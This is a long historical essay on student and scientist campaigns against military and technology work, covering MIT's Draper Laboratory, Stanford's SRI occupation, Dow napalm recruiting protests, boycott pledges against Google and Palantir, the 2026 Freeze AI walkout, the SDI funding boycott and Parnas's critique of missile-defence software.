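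Draper Laboratory became a self-governing division of MIT in June 1970 and an independent non-profit corporation on 1 July 1973. Its managers had also considered staff ownership and a sale to a defence contractor. MIT's *Report of the President* (1972) shows that the decision had little short-term effect on the amount of research. In the table below, the 1972 figures are forecasts, and the 1970 figure for Draper is calculated from MIT's reported 8% fall.

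| Research spending, $ million | 1970 | 1971 | 1972 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Draper Laboratory | about 50 | 46 | 43 |
| Lincoln Laboratory | 64 | 59 | 70 |
| MIT campus, all sponsors | 58 | 62 | 69 |
| Total | about 172 | 167 | 182 |

Draper's staff fell by about 10% over the year, to 1,714. Apollo was winding down and NASA's funding was shrinking, so the protests explain at most part of that decline. In 1971, while the laboratory was still a division of MIT, the Navy gave it responsibility for the whole Trident I guidance system. The missile entered service in October 1979. Draper later designed guidance for the Air Force's MX missile and the Navy's Trident II, and by 1988 it again employed slightly more than 2,000 people. After the Cold War ended, lower defence spending reduced its staff to 1,104 by 1995.

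Separation made the weapons work easier in some ways. Draper could make decisions without going through MIT's hierarchy and charge a fee on its contracts to build up reserves. Its president, Robert Duffy, a retired Air Force general, chaired a Pentagon task force in 1975, according to a Defense Science Board document. MIT students also continued to do research at the laboratory, and 725 of them completed graduate degrees while doing so in its first 25 years of independence.

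Lincoln Laboratory never left MIT. *MIT Lincoln Laboratory*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, lists a staff of 4,500 and a budget of $1 billion in fiscal 2024, which is roughly double the laboratory's 1970 spending, adjusted for inflation.

### Stanford's nine-day occupation

In May 1966, three years before Stanford's crisis, news of secret CIA contracts at other universities led administrators to admit that the CIA had paid the Stanford Electronics Laboratories for eight years to study surveillance and electronic communications, according to *The Cold War and American Science* (Leslie, 1993). Fifty students and professors picketed the administration. A faculty subcommittee then studied the issue for a year and largely endorsed existing practice. Frederick Terman, who had built up Stanford's engineering, argued that academic freedom included a professor's freedom to do secret work. He added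 that Harvard officially banned such work but let its faculty do it as consultants or jointly with MIT.

The larger target was the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), which the university had set up in 1946 to do contract research for industry. Commercial clients did not bring in enough money, so a new director sought military contracts. By 1965 the armed forces supplied about 64% of SRI's revenue. By 1968 SRI had 1,500 professional staff, compared with 1,000 faculty at the university, and its projects included chemical weapons and counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand.

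Activists began leaking details of this work in 1965, apparently with help from inside SRI. They later compiled lists of the campus laboratories' contract numbers, sponsors and dollar amounts, which A3M Reunion's *Historical Archive* preserves. Compiling the lists was slow clerical work, but it gave people who had never thought about electronics research specific facts to argue about.

A committee of students and faculty considered what to do about SRI. Most members wanted to sell the institute to itself, with covenants against chemical weapons, counterinsurgency and other "morally offensive" research. A radical minority wanted Stanford to take control of SRI and convert it.

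On 9 April 1969, before the trustees had decided, students seized the Applied Electronics Laboratory, where Stanford did most of its classified research. They held it for nine days, ran a child-care centre there, and used the laboratory's print shop to publish what they knew about its contracts. They left when the president threatened to suspend them. On 18 April, some 8,000 people attended an outdoor meeting and voted overwhelmingly to commend the movement for drawing attention to the research. About half pledged to reoccupy the building or find another way to force the administration to act if the trustees did not respond acceptably by mid-May.

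The dean of engineering, Joseph Pettit, tried to head off harsher rules by announcing that the school would accept no more classified contracts. On 24 April, 15 days after the occupation began, the academic senate passed guidelines that effectively ended classified research on campus. Almost three years of inquiry and argument had not changed the practice. Of all the changes at the two universities, activists can most plausibly claim to have caused this one, although the earlier exposures had prepared the faculty for it.

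The protesters had much less influence over SRI. On 13 May the trustees voted to separate it from the university without restrictions, rejecting even the moderate majority's covenants. They argued that restraints would cripple a first-rate research institute, and that a merger with the university would go against the strong wishes of SRI's staff. A poll had found little sympathy among employees for any limits on contracts. Students blocked the entrance to an SRI building, and police drove them back with clubs and tear gas and arrested 16 people. Activism fell sharply as examinations approached.

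Under the terms the trustees presented in January 1970, SRI would pay Stanford 1% of its gross operating revenue each year, up to a total of $25 million. At the 1969 revenue of $58 million, reaching that total would have taken 43 years.

The new rules disqualified a total of about $2 million in contracts, but some of the forbidden campus work moved elsewhere. One Stanford laboratory had closed by the autumn of 1969, and 25 of its staff went to SRI with $800,000 in contracts.

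The protests also provoked a backlash. Hundreds of engineering alumni wrote to Pettit, most of them urging a harder line with the students. Stanford's president, Kenneth Pitzer, who opposed the war, resigned in June 1970. Leslie concludes that conservative threats to withhold financial support forced Pitzer out, though the radicals had caused more daily trouble. The university later dismissed a tenured English professor, H. Bruce Franklin, for heckling a speaker and for allegedly urging an attack on its computer centre.

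### Why conversion mostly failed

Activists at both universities had expected separation and argued that if a university sold its laboratory, the same engineers would keep designing the same weapons for the same customer, and the campus would lose what influence it had. In its guidelines, reproduced in Altenberg's *A3M (April Third Movement), Stanford University*, the Stanford movement said that peace required new "centers of research for peaceful purposes" as well as an end to war research. Stanford and SRI already had the scientists and buildings for such a centre.

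A small case at MIT suggested that a laboratory could shift from defence to civilian work. In 1966 MIT's Fluid Mechanics Laboratory held $300,000 in defence contracts, all related to missile re-entry and space exploration. After months of meetings, its researchers decided that the balance was wrong and looked for civilian problems that needed the same physics. They found smoke from power stations, the desalination of seawater and the spread of bladder infections. By 1969 the laboratory's outside funding had doubled, and only 35% of it came from defence.

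The laboratory converted mostly by adding civilian work. If the $300,000 was all its outside money in 1966, its defence funding fell by less than a third, to about $210,000. Even this change depended on the laboratory being small and unclassified and on its staff wanting it, and many of its grant applications still failed.

The big laboratories lacked those advantages. Draper told The Harvard Crimson that there was no objection to starting a laboratory for urban problems, but asked, "why tear down what we've already built up?" Draper also predicted that there would be too little civilian money and that some researchers would leave for better-paid work. Money did prove scarce, and MIT reported in 1971 that support for new work on the environment and health was difficult to obtain. A year after the decision, Lincoln had 28 people working on air traffic control, up from 10, and about four of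 the senior staff at Draper's laboratory worked full time on clinical research. The number of jobs listed with MIT for its alumni had just fallen by a quarter, so an engineer with a secure job on a missile project had good reason to keep it.

A university that refused the Pentagon's money could not create another customer of the same size. On the day of the MIT stoppage, Senator George McGovern introduced a bill for a national commission on converting the economy to peacetime work, which Bridger describes as a symbolic gesture. Without federal money for conversion, each laboratory had to find its own sponsors, and it was much simpler for the trustees to separate the laboratories from the universities.

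### Separation at other universities

Students occupied Columbia's campus buildings in April 1968 mainly over the university's plan to build a gymnasium in a Harlem park and its connection with the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a Pentagon research organisation with several member universities. Physicists in IDA's Jason group were then working on an electronic barrier to stop North Vietnamese infiltration, as Bridger describes. Columbia gave up its membership, but IDA carried on and still advises the Pentagon. Columbia had no laboratory at IDA, so it lost little by leaving. The result mattered more as an example, and Stanford's acting president appointed the committee on SRI partly to avoid a similar confrontation.

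The University of Michigan's Willow Run Laboratories specialised in radar and infrared sensing, which the military used for surveillance. By 1973, after protests against classified research, the university had turned them into an independent non-profit, the Environmental Research Institute of Michigan. The new name reflected a real civilian use, since the same sensors can survey crops and forests, but the military work continued.

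At Caltech the objections came more than a decade later, mainly from faculty. The Army had set up a policy-analysis group, the Arroyo Center, at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, which Caltech manages for NASA. The professors got the centre removed without an occupation, and in 1984 it moved to the RAND Corporation, where it still works for the Army. An analysis group has little equipment and can move easily, so its departure did little to inconvenience the Army.

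### The rules on secrecy

The campus rules lasted much longer than the protests. MIT requires its provost's approval for any classified project on campus, and no provost approved one from 1975 to 2002. The 2002 report recommended keeping campus research open, even though it was written within a year of the September 11 attacks, when the government was pressing universities for tighter controls. On the five-step scale, this is a change of practice that survived both new leaders and a strong reason to abandon it.

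In 1984 the Defense Department proposed contract terms that would have let its reviewers restrict the publication of some unclassified research. The presidents of MIT, Caltech and Stanford told the White House that their universities would refuse such work. A senior Pentagon official took their side, and in 1985 the Reagan administration issued a directive that kept fundamental research unrestricted unless the government formally classified it. The universities succeeded without student protests, probably because they were defending openness, which all their researchers needed.

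In *A Report from the Front*, the Harvard physicist Harvey Brooks asked whether a university that accepts a military contract thereby endorses the policy behind it. A ban on classified work let universities avoid the question, because it restricted secrecy, not the purpose of the research. When Stanford students examined about 100 Defense Department contracts, they found that professors described the projects as broad questions of basic science, while the Pentagon's managers described narrower military applications. Open publication did not settle which description was right.

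The rule also let professors do secret work elsewhere. The MIT committee that defended the open campus recommended closer relations with Draper and suggested that faculty who needed classified material use it at Draper or Lincoln. Terman had described much the same arrangement between Harvard and MIT in 1966.

In the Mansfield Amendment, Congress briefly limited Pentagon research money to projects with a direct and apparent relationship to military interests, as Science for the People's *Resurgent Militarism in Academia* recounts. In principle this would have pushed basic science towards civilian sponsors and made the remaining military projects easier to recognise. But the next year's law let the Secretary of Defense fund any research that seemed potentially relevant, and MIT found the amendment's effect smaller than it had feared. The wider controversy faded in the mid-1970s, according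 to Science for the People.

### Disruption, violence and public support

Early on 24 August 1970, four young men blew up a van full of explosives outside the building that housed the Army Mathematics Research Center at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. They killed Robert Fassnacht, a physicist who was not involved in the Army's work. The explosion damaged the physics department most, and the mathematics centre stayed open.

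Many people in Madison later blamed the bombing for the collapse of the local antiwar movement. It gave moderate opponents of the centre a reason to keep their distance, but protest was declining elsewhere too. At Stanford, where nobody had died, some activists turned to breaking windows in 1970, and Leslie writes that the number of demonstrators then became insignificant. American troops were also leaving Vietnam, and fewer students faced the draft.

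Experiments can separate the effect of tactics from that of such events. *The Activist's Dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) reports six experiments in which people learned about protests of varying severity, for causes that included animal rights and opposition to abortion. Participants supported a movement less when its members blocked roads, damaged property or harmed others. In five of the six experiments, they also became less favourable to the cause itself. The paper attributes the lost support to participants judging the extreme acts immoral and no longer seeing themselves as similar to the protesters. The dilemma is that the acts that reduce support also attract attention and put pressure on institutions.

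A movement with several factions may partly avoid this. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, had 2,772 people read descriptions of the animal rights and climate movements. Participants supported a moderate group more when they had also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderates looked more reasonable by comparison. Radical demands without radical tactics did not have this effect.

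Pettit's decision at Stanford looks like a radical flank effect, since giving up classified contracts seemed a moderate step while students occupied a laboratory. The same pressure did not save the moderate proposal for SRI, and the trustees chose the option that took them out of the dispute. On the day the nine-day occupation ended, 8,000 people voted to commend the movement, which also fits badly with the idea that disruption always loses support. People on the campus knew the occupiers and could read the documents they had printed, whereas participants in experiments read a short description of strangers. The experiments are probably a better guide to how voters and donors react than to how a faculty will.

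Peace groups had demonstrated outside Draper Laboratory, near MIT, since 1973. In 1983 campaigners collected enough signatures for a referendum on making Cambridge a nuclear-free zone, which would have threatened the laboratory's work in the city. Morgan and colleagues recall that most observers expected the measure to pass easily. Draper's directors decided to fight it, partly to show campaigners in other cities that such efforts would be difficult and expensive. Their side raised money from all over the country, won the support of MIT's president, and named its committee Citizens Against a Research Ban. It appealed to free inquiry, the same principle activists had used against secret research in 1969. The measure lost by 60% to 40%.

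## Student boycotts of recruiters and student walkouts

Students who could not get a university to stop weapons research could still refuse to work for the companies that made the weapons. From 1966 they tried to drive Dow Chemical's recruiters off campus because the company made napalm, the burning jelly that American aircraft dropped on Vietnam. In 2018 and 2019 students pledged not to work for Google or for Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments. Students don't need a university's permission to boycott a recruiter, and those with several job offers give up little by joining.

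In theory, the pressure builds in stages. Fewer students apply, or more turn down offers. The employer then has to raise pay, settle for weaker candidates or leave jobs empty. Meanwhile, the publicity damages its reputation with customers and existing staff. Eventually, managers decide that the contested work is not worth the trouble and drop it.

A student boycott usually fails at the start because the employer can still fill its jobs. Some signers would never have applied, and the employer can replace the others with the next candidates on its list. It loses only the difference in value between each person who refuses and the replacement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,200 students sign a pledge and one in 50 of them would otherwise have joined the company. The company loses 24 recruits and hires 24 others. If each replacement is worth $50,000 a year less to the company, the boycott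 costs it $1.2 million a year, which is very little for a large technology company.

### Dow Chemical and napalm

Dow Chemical said in a public statement during the protests that the Air Force had developed a new napalm formula containing polystyrene in 1965 and asked Dow, a leading producer of polystyrene, to bid for the work. Dow added that other companies had made napalm but that it was by then the only producer. According to EBSCO, the others had stopped in response to protests and bad publicity. If so, the movement most clearly affected companies that few people now associate with napalm, and left the work with the company most willing to continue.

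Dow also looked easy to pressure. When TIME reported on the protests in autumn 1967, the company had sold the government $5.17 million of napalm that year, about 0.5% of its sales. Only about 100 of its 35,000 employees made napalm. Dow also sold cold medicines, antifreeze and Saran Wrap to the public, so it had a reputation to protect.

One of the first protests took place outside Dow's New York office in May 1966, according to The Pop History Dig. According to the Global Nonviolent Action Database's *US Students Campaign to Stop Dow Chemical Company From Manufacturing Napalm*, Berkeley students held the first campus demonstration that October, and a magazine published colour photographs of mutilated napalm victims in January 1967. The University of Illinois Library's *Academic Freedom and Free Speech at U of I* describes student protests and sit-ins "from Maine to California". Histories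 and news reports name at least nine campuses, and there were certainly many more.

The worst violence occurred at the University of Wisconsin in Madison. Students had blocked offices in February 1967 to protest Dow's recruiting. When the recruiters returned on 17 October, about 125 people picketed outside the Commerce Building and 15 to 20 protested quietly inside, according to UW–Madison. The next day students staged a sit-in, the university called the city police, and officers beat the demonstrators with clubs. Students responded by throwing stones. TIME reported at least 65 people hurt and nine students arrested, while the Global Nonviolent Action Database lists 75 injured protesters and 10 injured officers.

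The clash did not discourage students elsewhere. That month, 250 Harvard students barricaded Frederick Leavitt, a Dow laboratory director, in a conference room for seven hours. At Indiana University, about 35 students forced their way into the lobby outside Dow's interview rooms on 30 October, as Indiana University Libraries' *1967 Dow Chemical Sit-in part 1* describes. Discipline did little to deter students either. At the University of California, Santa Barbara, a student judicial board punished nine people for a December sit-in, mostly with censures and warnings. Seven students told the campus newspaper they would do it again, and Dow's next visit, in February 1968, drew a larger and better organised protest, according to *Transnational Chemical Corporation Reached into UCSB*.

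The protests did not keep students away from Dow. TIME reported that the company's recruiters interviewed 9,595 students between 1 September and 1 March, apparently in the 1967–68 season, 900 more (about 10%) than in the same months a year earlier. College placement officers thought the publicity might have helped, because many students went to see Dow just to defy the demonstrators or to defend the company's right to recruit.

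The figures come from Dow and count interviews, not how many good candidates accepted an offer. Some students presumably came to make a point and did not want a job. But TIME had also reported in the autumn that Dow was signing up graduates at about the same pace as the year before, so Dow is unlikely to have lost many recruits without the interview figures showing it.

The protesters and the students Dow wanted to hire were probably mostly different people. Koch, a newly married chemical engineering student at Wisconsin who had worked part-time through college, interviewed with Dow despite the disruption, was offered a research post, and stayed for about 34 years. A boycott by historians or sociologists would not have left that job empty. But Dow's chief recruiter, Ramon Rolf, worried about missing the "real bright, sensitive individual" who would not want to push through a mob. Rolf could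 not say how many such people Dow had missed, and nobody has measured it since.

In 1967 some of Dow's directors wanted to stop making napalm, but the board voted to carry on, according to a PBS programme quoted in International Business Times' *The Smell Of Napalm On 'Mad Men'*. Campaigners argued among themselves over whether to persuade the company or disrupt it. In May 1968 they told the board what napalm did to people, and the board again chose to renew the contract. The company's president, Herbert Doan, said that napalm had no economic importance to Dow and that the company made it on principle, as a duty to a democratic country at war. Managers who think this way will not give in just because the contract is small. Dow responded to the students with a public relations campaign, and began to study student organising on each campus before sending recruiters there.

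Dow stopped making napalm in 1969, but accounts differ on why. TIME's *Corporations* reported late that year that the contract had expired in May and that Dow had "quietly stopped" production. The Global Nonviolent Action Database says that Dow lost its bid for a new contract in June, and that it is unclear whether the stigma played a part. Beachcomber's *Napalm Burned at City Hall*, a local history from California, says that Dow gave up the contract because of the bad publicity.

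Dow more likely stopped making napalm because it lost the bid. If it had stopped to protect its reputation, it would have wanted people to know, yet Notre Dame students locked up a Dow recruiter over napalm some months after production had ended. The protests may still have influenced Dow if they made it care less about winning and so bid high. That would reconcile the accounts, but it is a guess.

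Beachcomber reports that the military's napalm contract went to a local subsidiary of the American Electric Company, and that protesters planned to demonstrate at Long Beach City Hall in December 1969. The new contractor was little known. It probably had few campus recruiters for students to protest against, and it had no consumer product like Dow's Saran Wrap for shoppers to boycott. The Global Nonviolent Action Database gives the campaign zero points out of six for achieving its demands, because universities neither banned Dow's recruiters nor sold their shares in the company. But students had made napalm notorious, and people still associate it with Dow.

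### The pledges against Google and Palantir

In the summer of 2018, after Google had announced that it would let the Maven contract lapse, more than 100 students at Stanford and other universities pledged to refuse job interviews with the company. They said they opposed the weaponisation of technology by companies such as Google and Microsoft, and wanted Google to promise to stay out of military work permanently. Many of them were studying the subjects Google hired for, unlike many of the students who held sit-ins against Dow. But Google received applications from around the world, and 100 students were too few to affect how many engineers it could hire. No published data show any effect on its recruitment.

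The campaign against Palantir was larger. US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) used the company's software to manage investigations and find people. Mijente, a Latino advocacy organisation, ran a campaign called #NoTechForICE, and by the end of 2019 more than 1,200 students at 17 colleges had pledged not to work for Palantir until it ended its contracts with ICE. The boycott was well designed because it made a single, checkable demand, so the company knew exactly what would end it.

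Palantir did not end the contracts. ICE had renewed the main one in August 2019, for about $49 million over three years. The same month, the organisers of the Grace Hopper Celebration, a large conference for women in computing where many companies recruit, dropped Palantir as a sponsor after a petition. Palantir lost a place to meet candidates. The conference could make this decision by itself, as a university could when it closed a campus to secret research.

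In April 2025 ICE awarded Palantir another $30 million, for a system called ImmigrationOS that helps the agency choose and track people for deportation. The pledge did not stop Palantir from growing from about 2,400 employees in 2020 to more than 3,900 at the end of 2024. It may have kept some good engineers away, but Palantir does not publish how many graduates turn it down.

Palantir has since turned its unpopularity on campus into a recruiting pitch. In 2025 it opened a paid fellowship for school leavers who were not going to university, and advertised it as a way to skip debt and "indoctrination". The Wall Street Journal reported in November that more than 500 people had applied and 22 had got places. In August, chief executive Alex Karp had told CNBC that he wanted to multiply revenue by ten while cutting the workforce from 4,100 to 3,600. A boycott puts little pressure on an employer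 that plans to hire fewer people, and Palantir's immigration work was still intact at the start of 2026.

### Facebook's acceptance rate

The best-known evidence that graduates can turn against a technology company comes from Facebook, which faced no comparable student pledge. In March 2018 newspapers revealed that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on tens of millions of Facebook users without their consent. In May 2019 CNBC reported, citing former Facebook recruiters, that graduates of top universities had accepted an average of 85% of the company's offers in the 2017–18 school year, but between 35% and 55% by December 2018. Facebook said the figures were wrong.

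If these acceptance rates are roughly right, the effect was much bigger than any found for an organised boycott. An employer that wants 100 graduates has to make about 118 offers if 85% accept but about 222 if 45% accept, so at the lower rate it must go a good deal further down its list of candidates. Facebook could make more offers, though, and its total workforce still grew by 36% in the year to March 2019.

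Scandal explains the drop better than protest does, because the scandal reached every student who followed the news and there was no large pledge for them to sign. Part of the drop may also be due to Facebook's share price, which fell by about 40% between July and December 2018 and made pay in shares less attractive. The comparison may also be unfair, since one figure covers a whole school year and the other stops in December, when some students are still deciding. Showing how much of the drop was specific to Facebook would require the same figures for Google or Microsoft over the same months.

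The refusals also led to no particular change of policy, perhaps because the students who turned Facebook down had not asked for one. The company did tighten its handling of data, but US regulators were also investigating it, and they fined it $5 billion in July 2019. A scandal may reduce applications more than a pledge does, but managers can learn from a pledge what they would have to do to get the applicants back. Organizers might achieve the most by circulating a pledge with a specific demand just after bad news has made students receptive. Nobody seems to have tried this on a large scale.

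### Few boycotts of frontier developers

Very few students have organised to refuse work at frontier developers. By early December 2026, no public pledge against OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind had come close to the scale of the Palantir campaign. Yoshua Bengio's call in October for safety-minded people to leave frontier companies was aimed at current employees. Individuals do turn down jobs at these companies, but the companies can't respond to their reasons unless they hear them.

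Student protest has mostly taken other forms. On 23 April 2026, students across the California State University system demonstrated against renewing its contract for ChatGPT Edu, a version of OpenAI's chatbot for universities. The system had paid nearly $17 million, and the protesters objected to the cost, the environmental effects and where OpenAI puts its money, The Orion (2026) reported. Protesting against OpenAI as a supplier gives students more direct leverage than a job boycott, because one university administration can cancel the sale, although the lost revenue would matter little to OpenAI.

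Many students who dislike AI also depend on it. A Lumina Foundation and Gallup study found that 57% of American college students use AI for coursework at least weekly, and about one in five use it daily, according to ThePrint (2026). In the same spring, graduates at the University of Central Florida booed a speaker who compared the rise of AI to the industrial revolution. This hostility is broad, but expressing it takes much less commitment than pledging to turn down a well-paid job.

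### The walkout of 20 October 2026

On 20 October 2026, students and other activists walked out in what the organisers called a National Walkout to Freeze AI. It was the largest coordinated student action on AI so far, but it included no demands of employers' recruiters. The main organiser was Irreplaceable, a non-profit that climate activists and leaders of civil rights organisations and national labour unions had launched in August, according to KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026). More than 20 groups joined as partners, including the Sunrise Movement, Public Citizen and National Nurses United, according to Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI*.

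A notice for an MIT workshop a week earlier, *Taking Collective Action to Shape AI Policy* (2026), states the demand most clearly, calling on developers to pause AI development until there is a plan for "safety, public oversight, and shared benefits". Irreplaceable sums up its aims as a say, a stake and a slowdown. The say is about who decides how AI gets used, the stake is about who profits from it, and the slowdown means preventing AI systems that threaten humanity's existence.

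The demand is much broader than those of the Dow or Palantir campaigns, and nobody has yet defined what plan would be good enough or who would approve it. This vagueness helps the organisers, because a nurse worried about automation and a student worried about extinction can join the same protest.

Turnout was modest where reporters counted it. About two dozen people gathered outside OpenAI's office in San Francisco. Dozens of students from different departments took part at the State University of New York at Purchase, and others walked out at Fordham University, according to News 12's *Students across New York join nationwide ‘AI freeze’ walkout* (2026). Two days before the walkout, Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) reported that organisers expected students from MIT, Harvard and at least five other institutions at the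 State House. KQED put the number of cities and campuses at 50.

No reliable national total exists. If 50 people had turned out at each of 50 sites, the total would have been 2,500, though a few big rallies could have raised it considerably. Bridger's figure for the research stoppage of March 1969 is about 50,000 students at roughly 50 universities. But that protest came four years into a large ground war, when male students faced the draft, while Irreplaceable was barely two months old.

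Even the protesters outside OpenAI's office were calling on Congress to pause development so that the public could set rules. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* is a timetable for federal legislation. It calls for building a base in 2026, pressing candidates in the 2028 election, and having binding rules in force by 1 January 2030. It doesn't include a recruitment boycott. Leaving one out makes sense if the goal is a freeze, which no company could bring about alone, but it also means that students are not, at least for now, withholding the labor that employers want from them.

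The walkout produced no visible concession from OpenAI. Congress had not passed a freeze by early December, but six weeks is too short a time to judge a campaign for federal law. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill for a temporary pause in early September, before the walkout, so the bill was not a result of it. If anything, employees of the developers helped the students. Irreplaceable's walkout page quotes researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic who say that AI could kill everyone, which is likely to persuade a sceptical undergraduate more than an activist's own warning would.

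### Bargaining power in a weak job market

Ryan Dolinsky, who studies mathematics and computer science at Purchase, joined the walkout partly out of concern that AI would replace coding and other entry-level jobs. That fear is well founded. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used payroll records to show that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022, while older developers did much better. A shortage of entry-level jobs also undermines a boycott, because students who may not get an offer can hardly threaten to refuse one, and employers that are replacing junior engineers with software will not mind having fewer applicants.

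Student boycotts struggle because even unpopular companies attract far more applicants than they need. Palantir's fellowship had about 23 applicants for each place, so if half had refused to apply on principle, 11 or 12 would still have competed for each one. The Palantir pledge circulated in 2019, when computer science graduates at good universities could expect several offers, and it still failed. This objection to undergraduate boycotts seems to me hard to answer.

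The objection that developers can easily replace people who refuse to work for them is weaker for people finishing doctorates in machine learning. North American universities award roughly 2,000 doctorates in computer science a year, about a fifth of them, or some 400, to people specialising in AI. According to Stanford's AI Index, about 70% of new AI doctorates went into industry in 2022. Forty of them acting together would be a tenth of the year's graduates, whereas 40 undergraduates would be a negligible share of applicants. The difference in value to the developer between the person who refuses and the next candidate is also larger. If ten new researchers refuse a developer and each replacement is worth $1 million a year less to it, the cost is $10 million a year, eight times the cost of the 1,200 signatures in the earlier example.

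Graduate students who boycott a developer have limited power. Frontier developers also recruit physicists and mathematicians, hire from abroad and take staff from one another. The shortage that matters most to them is of researchers with a long record, which few new PhD graduates have. Yet graduate students have some advantages over employees. They have no unvested shares to lose and no manager who can dismiss them, and they can often take a university post or a job at a rival. A few dozen research groups train many of the people developers want most, so these students know each other and can more easily find out who else would join.

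A boycott pledge among students would need a demand that one company could meet alone, such as publishing safety tests before release or letting staff speak to regulators. It would also have a drawback related to Rolf's worry about sensitive candidates. The graduates most troubled by a developer's conduct are the ones most likely to stay away, so if the developer never gives in, it ends up with fewer employees who would sign the next employee letter.

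## Scientists' pledges to refuse weapons work

A scientist who already has a research post can refuse a particular grant, contract or project, which is more specific than refusing a job interview. In a refusal pledge, many scientists publicly promise to do this. Governments and employers have reason to worry about a pledge if it meets four conditions. The promise has to be precise enough that everyone would agree when a signer had broken it. Signers have to give up something they want, since turning down money they never wanted proves little. The signers have to be necessary to the work. Outsiders have to be able to check whether signers keep their word.

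A few scientists may be able to stop a weapons project by refusing to work on it, if the project needs them. In 1957, eighteen of West Germany's most prominent scientists refused to take part in a proposed atomic bomb project, and Nadis (1988), in *After the Boycott*, credits them with stopping it. That probably overstates their influence, because West Germany had promised its allies in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons. But the government would have struggled to build a bomb without these scientists.

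### The boycott of Star Wars money

In March 1983 President Reagan called on scientists to make nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". His Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics called Star Wars, aimed to find and destroy Soviet missiles in flight. The Pentagon office that ran it set up a science branch, partly to bring in academics. The branch's director, James Ionson, said "People go where the bucks are" to explain its appeal.

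According to Physics Today, David Wright, a postdoctoral researcher, and Lisbeth Gronlund, a graduate student, began the campaign to refuse Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) money at Cornell in May 1985. Two physicists at the University of Illinois, John Kogut and Michael Weissman, soon joined them. In the version of the pledge quoted by the American Physical Society (APS), the signers promise "neither to solicit nor accept SDI funds". They explain that the programme's managers wanted prestigious universities involved to win support in Congress, and that they intend to withhold that prestige.

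Physics Today's *APS and Academy members polled on SDI; physicists mobilize* reported that 3,700 faculty members and 2,800 graduate students had signed the pledge by 13 May 1986, including majorities in 59 physics departments. Nadis later counted more than 7,000 American signers, including 57% of the faculty in the 20 highest-rated physics departments. Engineers were more interested in SDI contracts. The head of electrical engineering at Cornell estimated that a fifth to a quarter of the faculty had shown some interest, according to Physics Today.

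The pledge was precise because SDI money was identified as such, but similar work could be funded under another name. Harrison Barrett, a physicist at the University of Arizona, had worked on optical computing for 20 years with Air Force support. He could have drawn a "fine line" between Air Force and SDI money, but chose to concentrate on medical imaging instead.

Many signers risked little. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist, remarked that "signing a petition is relatively easy", and a theorist who would never have applied for SDI money gave up nothing. Officials then made signing riskier. In 1985 Colonel Paul Theuer, the director of an Army laboratory at Illinois, ordered an end to all collaboration with opponents of SDI, but withdrew the order after heavy criticism. Donald Hicks, the Pentagon's head of research, told senators that he did not want to fund anyone "outspoken in his rejection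 of department aims", even for basic research. These threats probably made the pledge more credible, since anyone with a Navy grant who signed was now risking that grant.

The Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) depended far more on staff at government and industrial laboratories, who could hardly sign a pledge not to work on it. Pierre Hohenberg of Bell Laboratories said that for them, signing was "the same as saying you want to quit your job". About 2,100 of them instead wrote to Congress, asking it to limit SDI to exploratory research.

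GAO's *Strategic Defense Initiative Program* (1986), a fact sheet by Congress's auditors, shows that universities received little of the programme's money. They held $18.6 million, or 1.9%, of the $959 million in 1985 contracts that the auditors could sort by type of contractor, while companies held 83%. If every university had refused, the programme would have kept 98% of this work. When leading physicists turned Ionson down, he said that "two second-rate scientists are as good as one first-rate one". His science branch expected its budget to grow from $28 million to $111 million in a year.

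Nobody seems to have published a check of the signers against the contracts, which would have been difficult to make. In March 1986 the SDI office's database contained only six of the 94 contracts that its science branch had awarded. At Tufts University, where the administration declined to enforce a faculty vote against SDI research, professors asked the university's monthly journal to mark the projects that involved SDI money. The journal had done so in one issue by the time Nadis wrote.

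Scientists disagreed about whether taking SDI money amounted to supporting the programme. Charles reported in *Low Profile for SDI Work on Campus* that J. R. Shealy, an electrical engineer at Cornell, saw SDI as a way to pay for research on growing semiconductor crystals. The Cornell physicist David Mermin argued that every application conveyed an "implicit scientific endorsement" to Congress, whatever disclaimers came with it. The campaign led Cornell to require researchers who applied for SDI money to state that the university did not permit classified research and that sponsors could not use its name in publicity. These rules answered part of Mermin's complaint, and they applied to the people who took the money as well as those who refused it.

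In *SDI Boycott Violates Academic Freedom*, Ruina shared the concern about SDI's goals but urged "extreme caution" about pressing colleagues to refuse. Anyone can decline to sign a pledge, so it is less open to this objection than a campus ban, which some of SDI's opponents at Cornell had considered and dropped. But 53 of the 73 physics professors at Illinois had signed by the end of September 1985, and the other 20 may well have felt some pressure to join them.

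### Parnas and the software nobody could test

David Parnas, a computer scientist at the University of Victoria in Canada, was one of nine people on a panel asked to advise the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI) office on battle-management computing. The panel paid $1,000 a day, according to The New York Times' *Scientist Quits Antimissile Panel, Saying Task Is Impossible* (1985). Parnas resigned on 28 June 1985 and sent the office eight short essays explaining why. His reasons were hard to dismiss as pacifism, because he had worked on software for military aircraft for more than eight years and did not object to weapons research in general.

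*Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) begins with why people can trust other machines. In most traditional engineering, a small change in the input causes a small change in the output, so a limited number of tests also covers the cases in between. Tests of software don't give this assurance, because one unexpected condition can send a program down a completely different path. Testing every case is also impossible. A program with only 100 independent yes-or-no conditions has about 10³⁰ combinations, and testing them all at a billion per second would take some 40 trillion years. Computer hardware also has enormous numbers of states, but it consists largely of copies of small circuits that engineers can test completely, whereas software has little such repetition.

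In practice, large programs become reliable because people use them, find the faults and repair them. Parnas recalled debugging notes on the walls of trucks that carried computers in Vietnam. A missile shield could not be made reliable this way, because nobody could rehearse a full nuclear attack and a real war would be over before a programmer could fix anything. The enemy could also change its missiles and decoys on the day, and its first strikes might knock out an unpredictable part of the computer network. Even if the software were perfect, nobody would have good grounds to believe it, so no government could safely rely on it and give up its own missiles.

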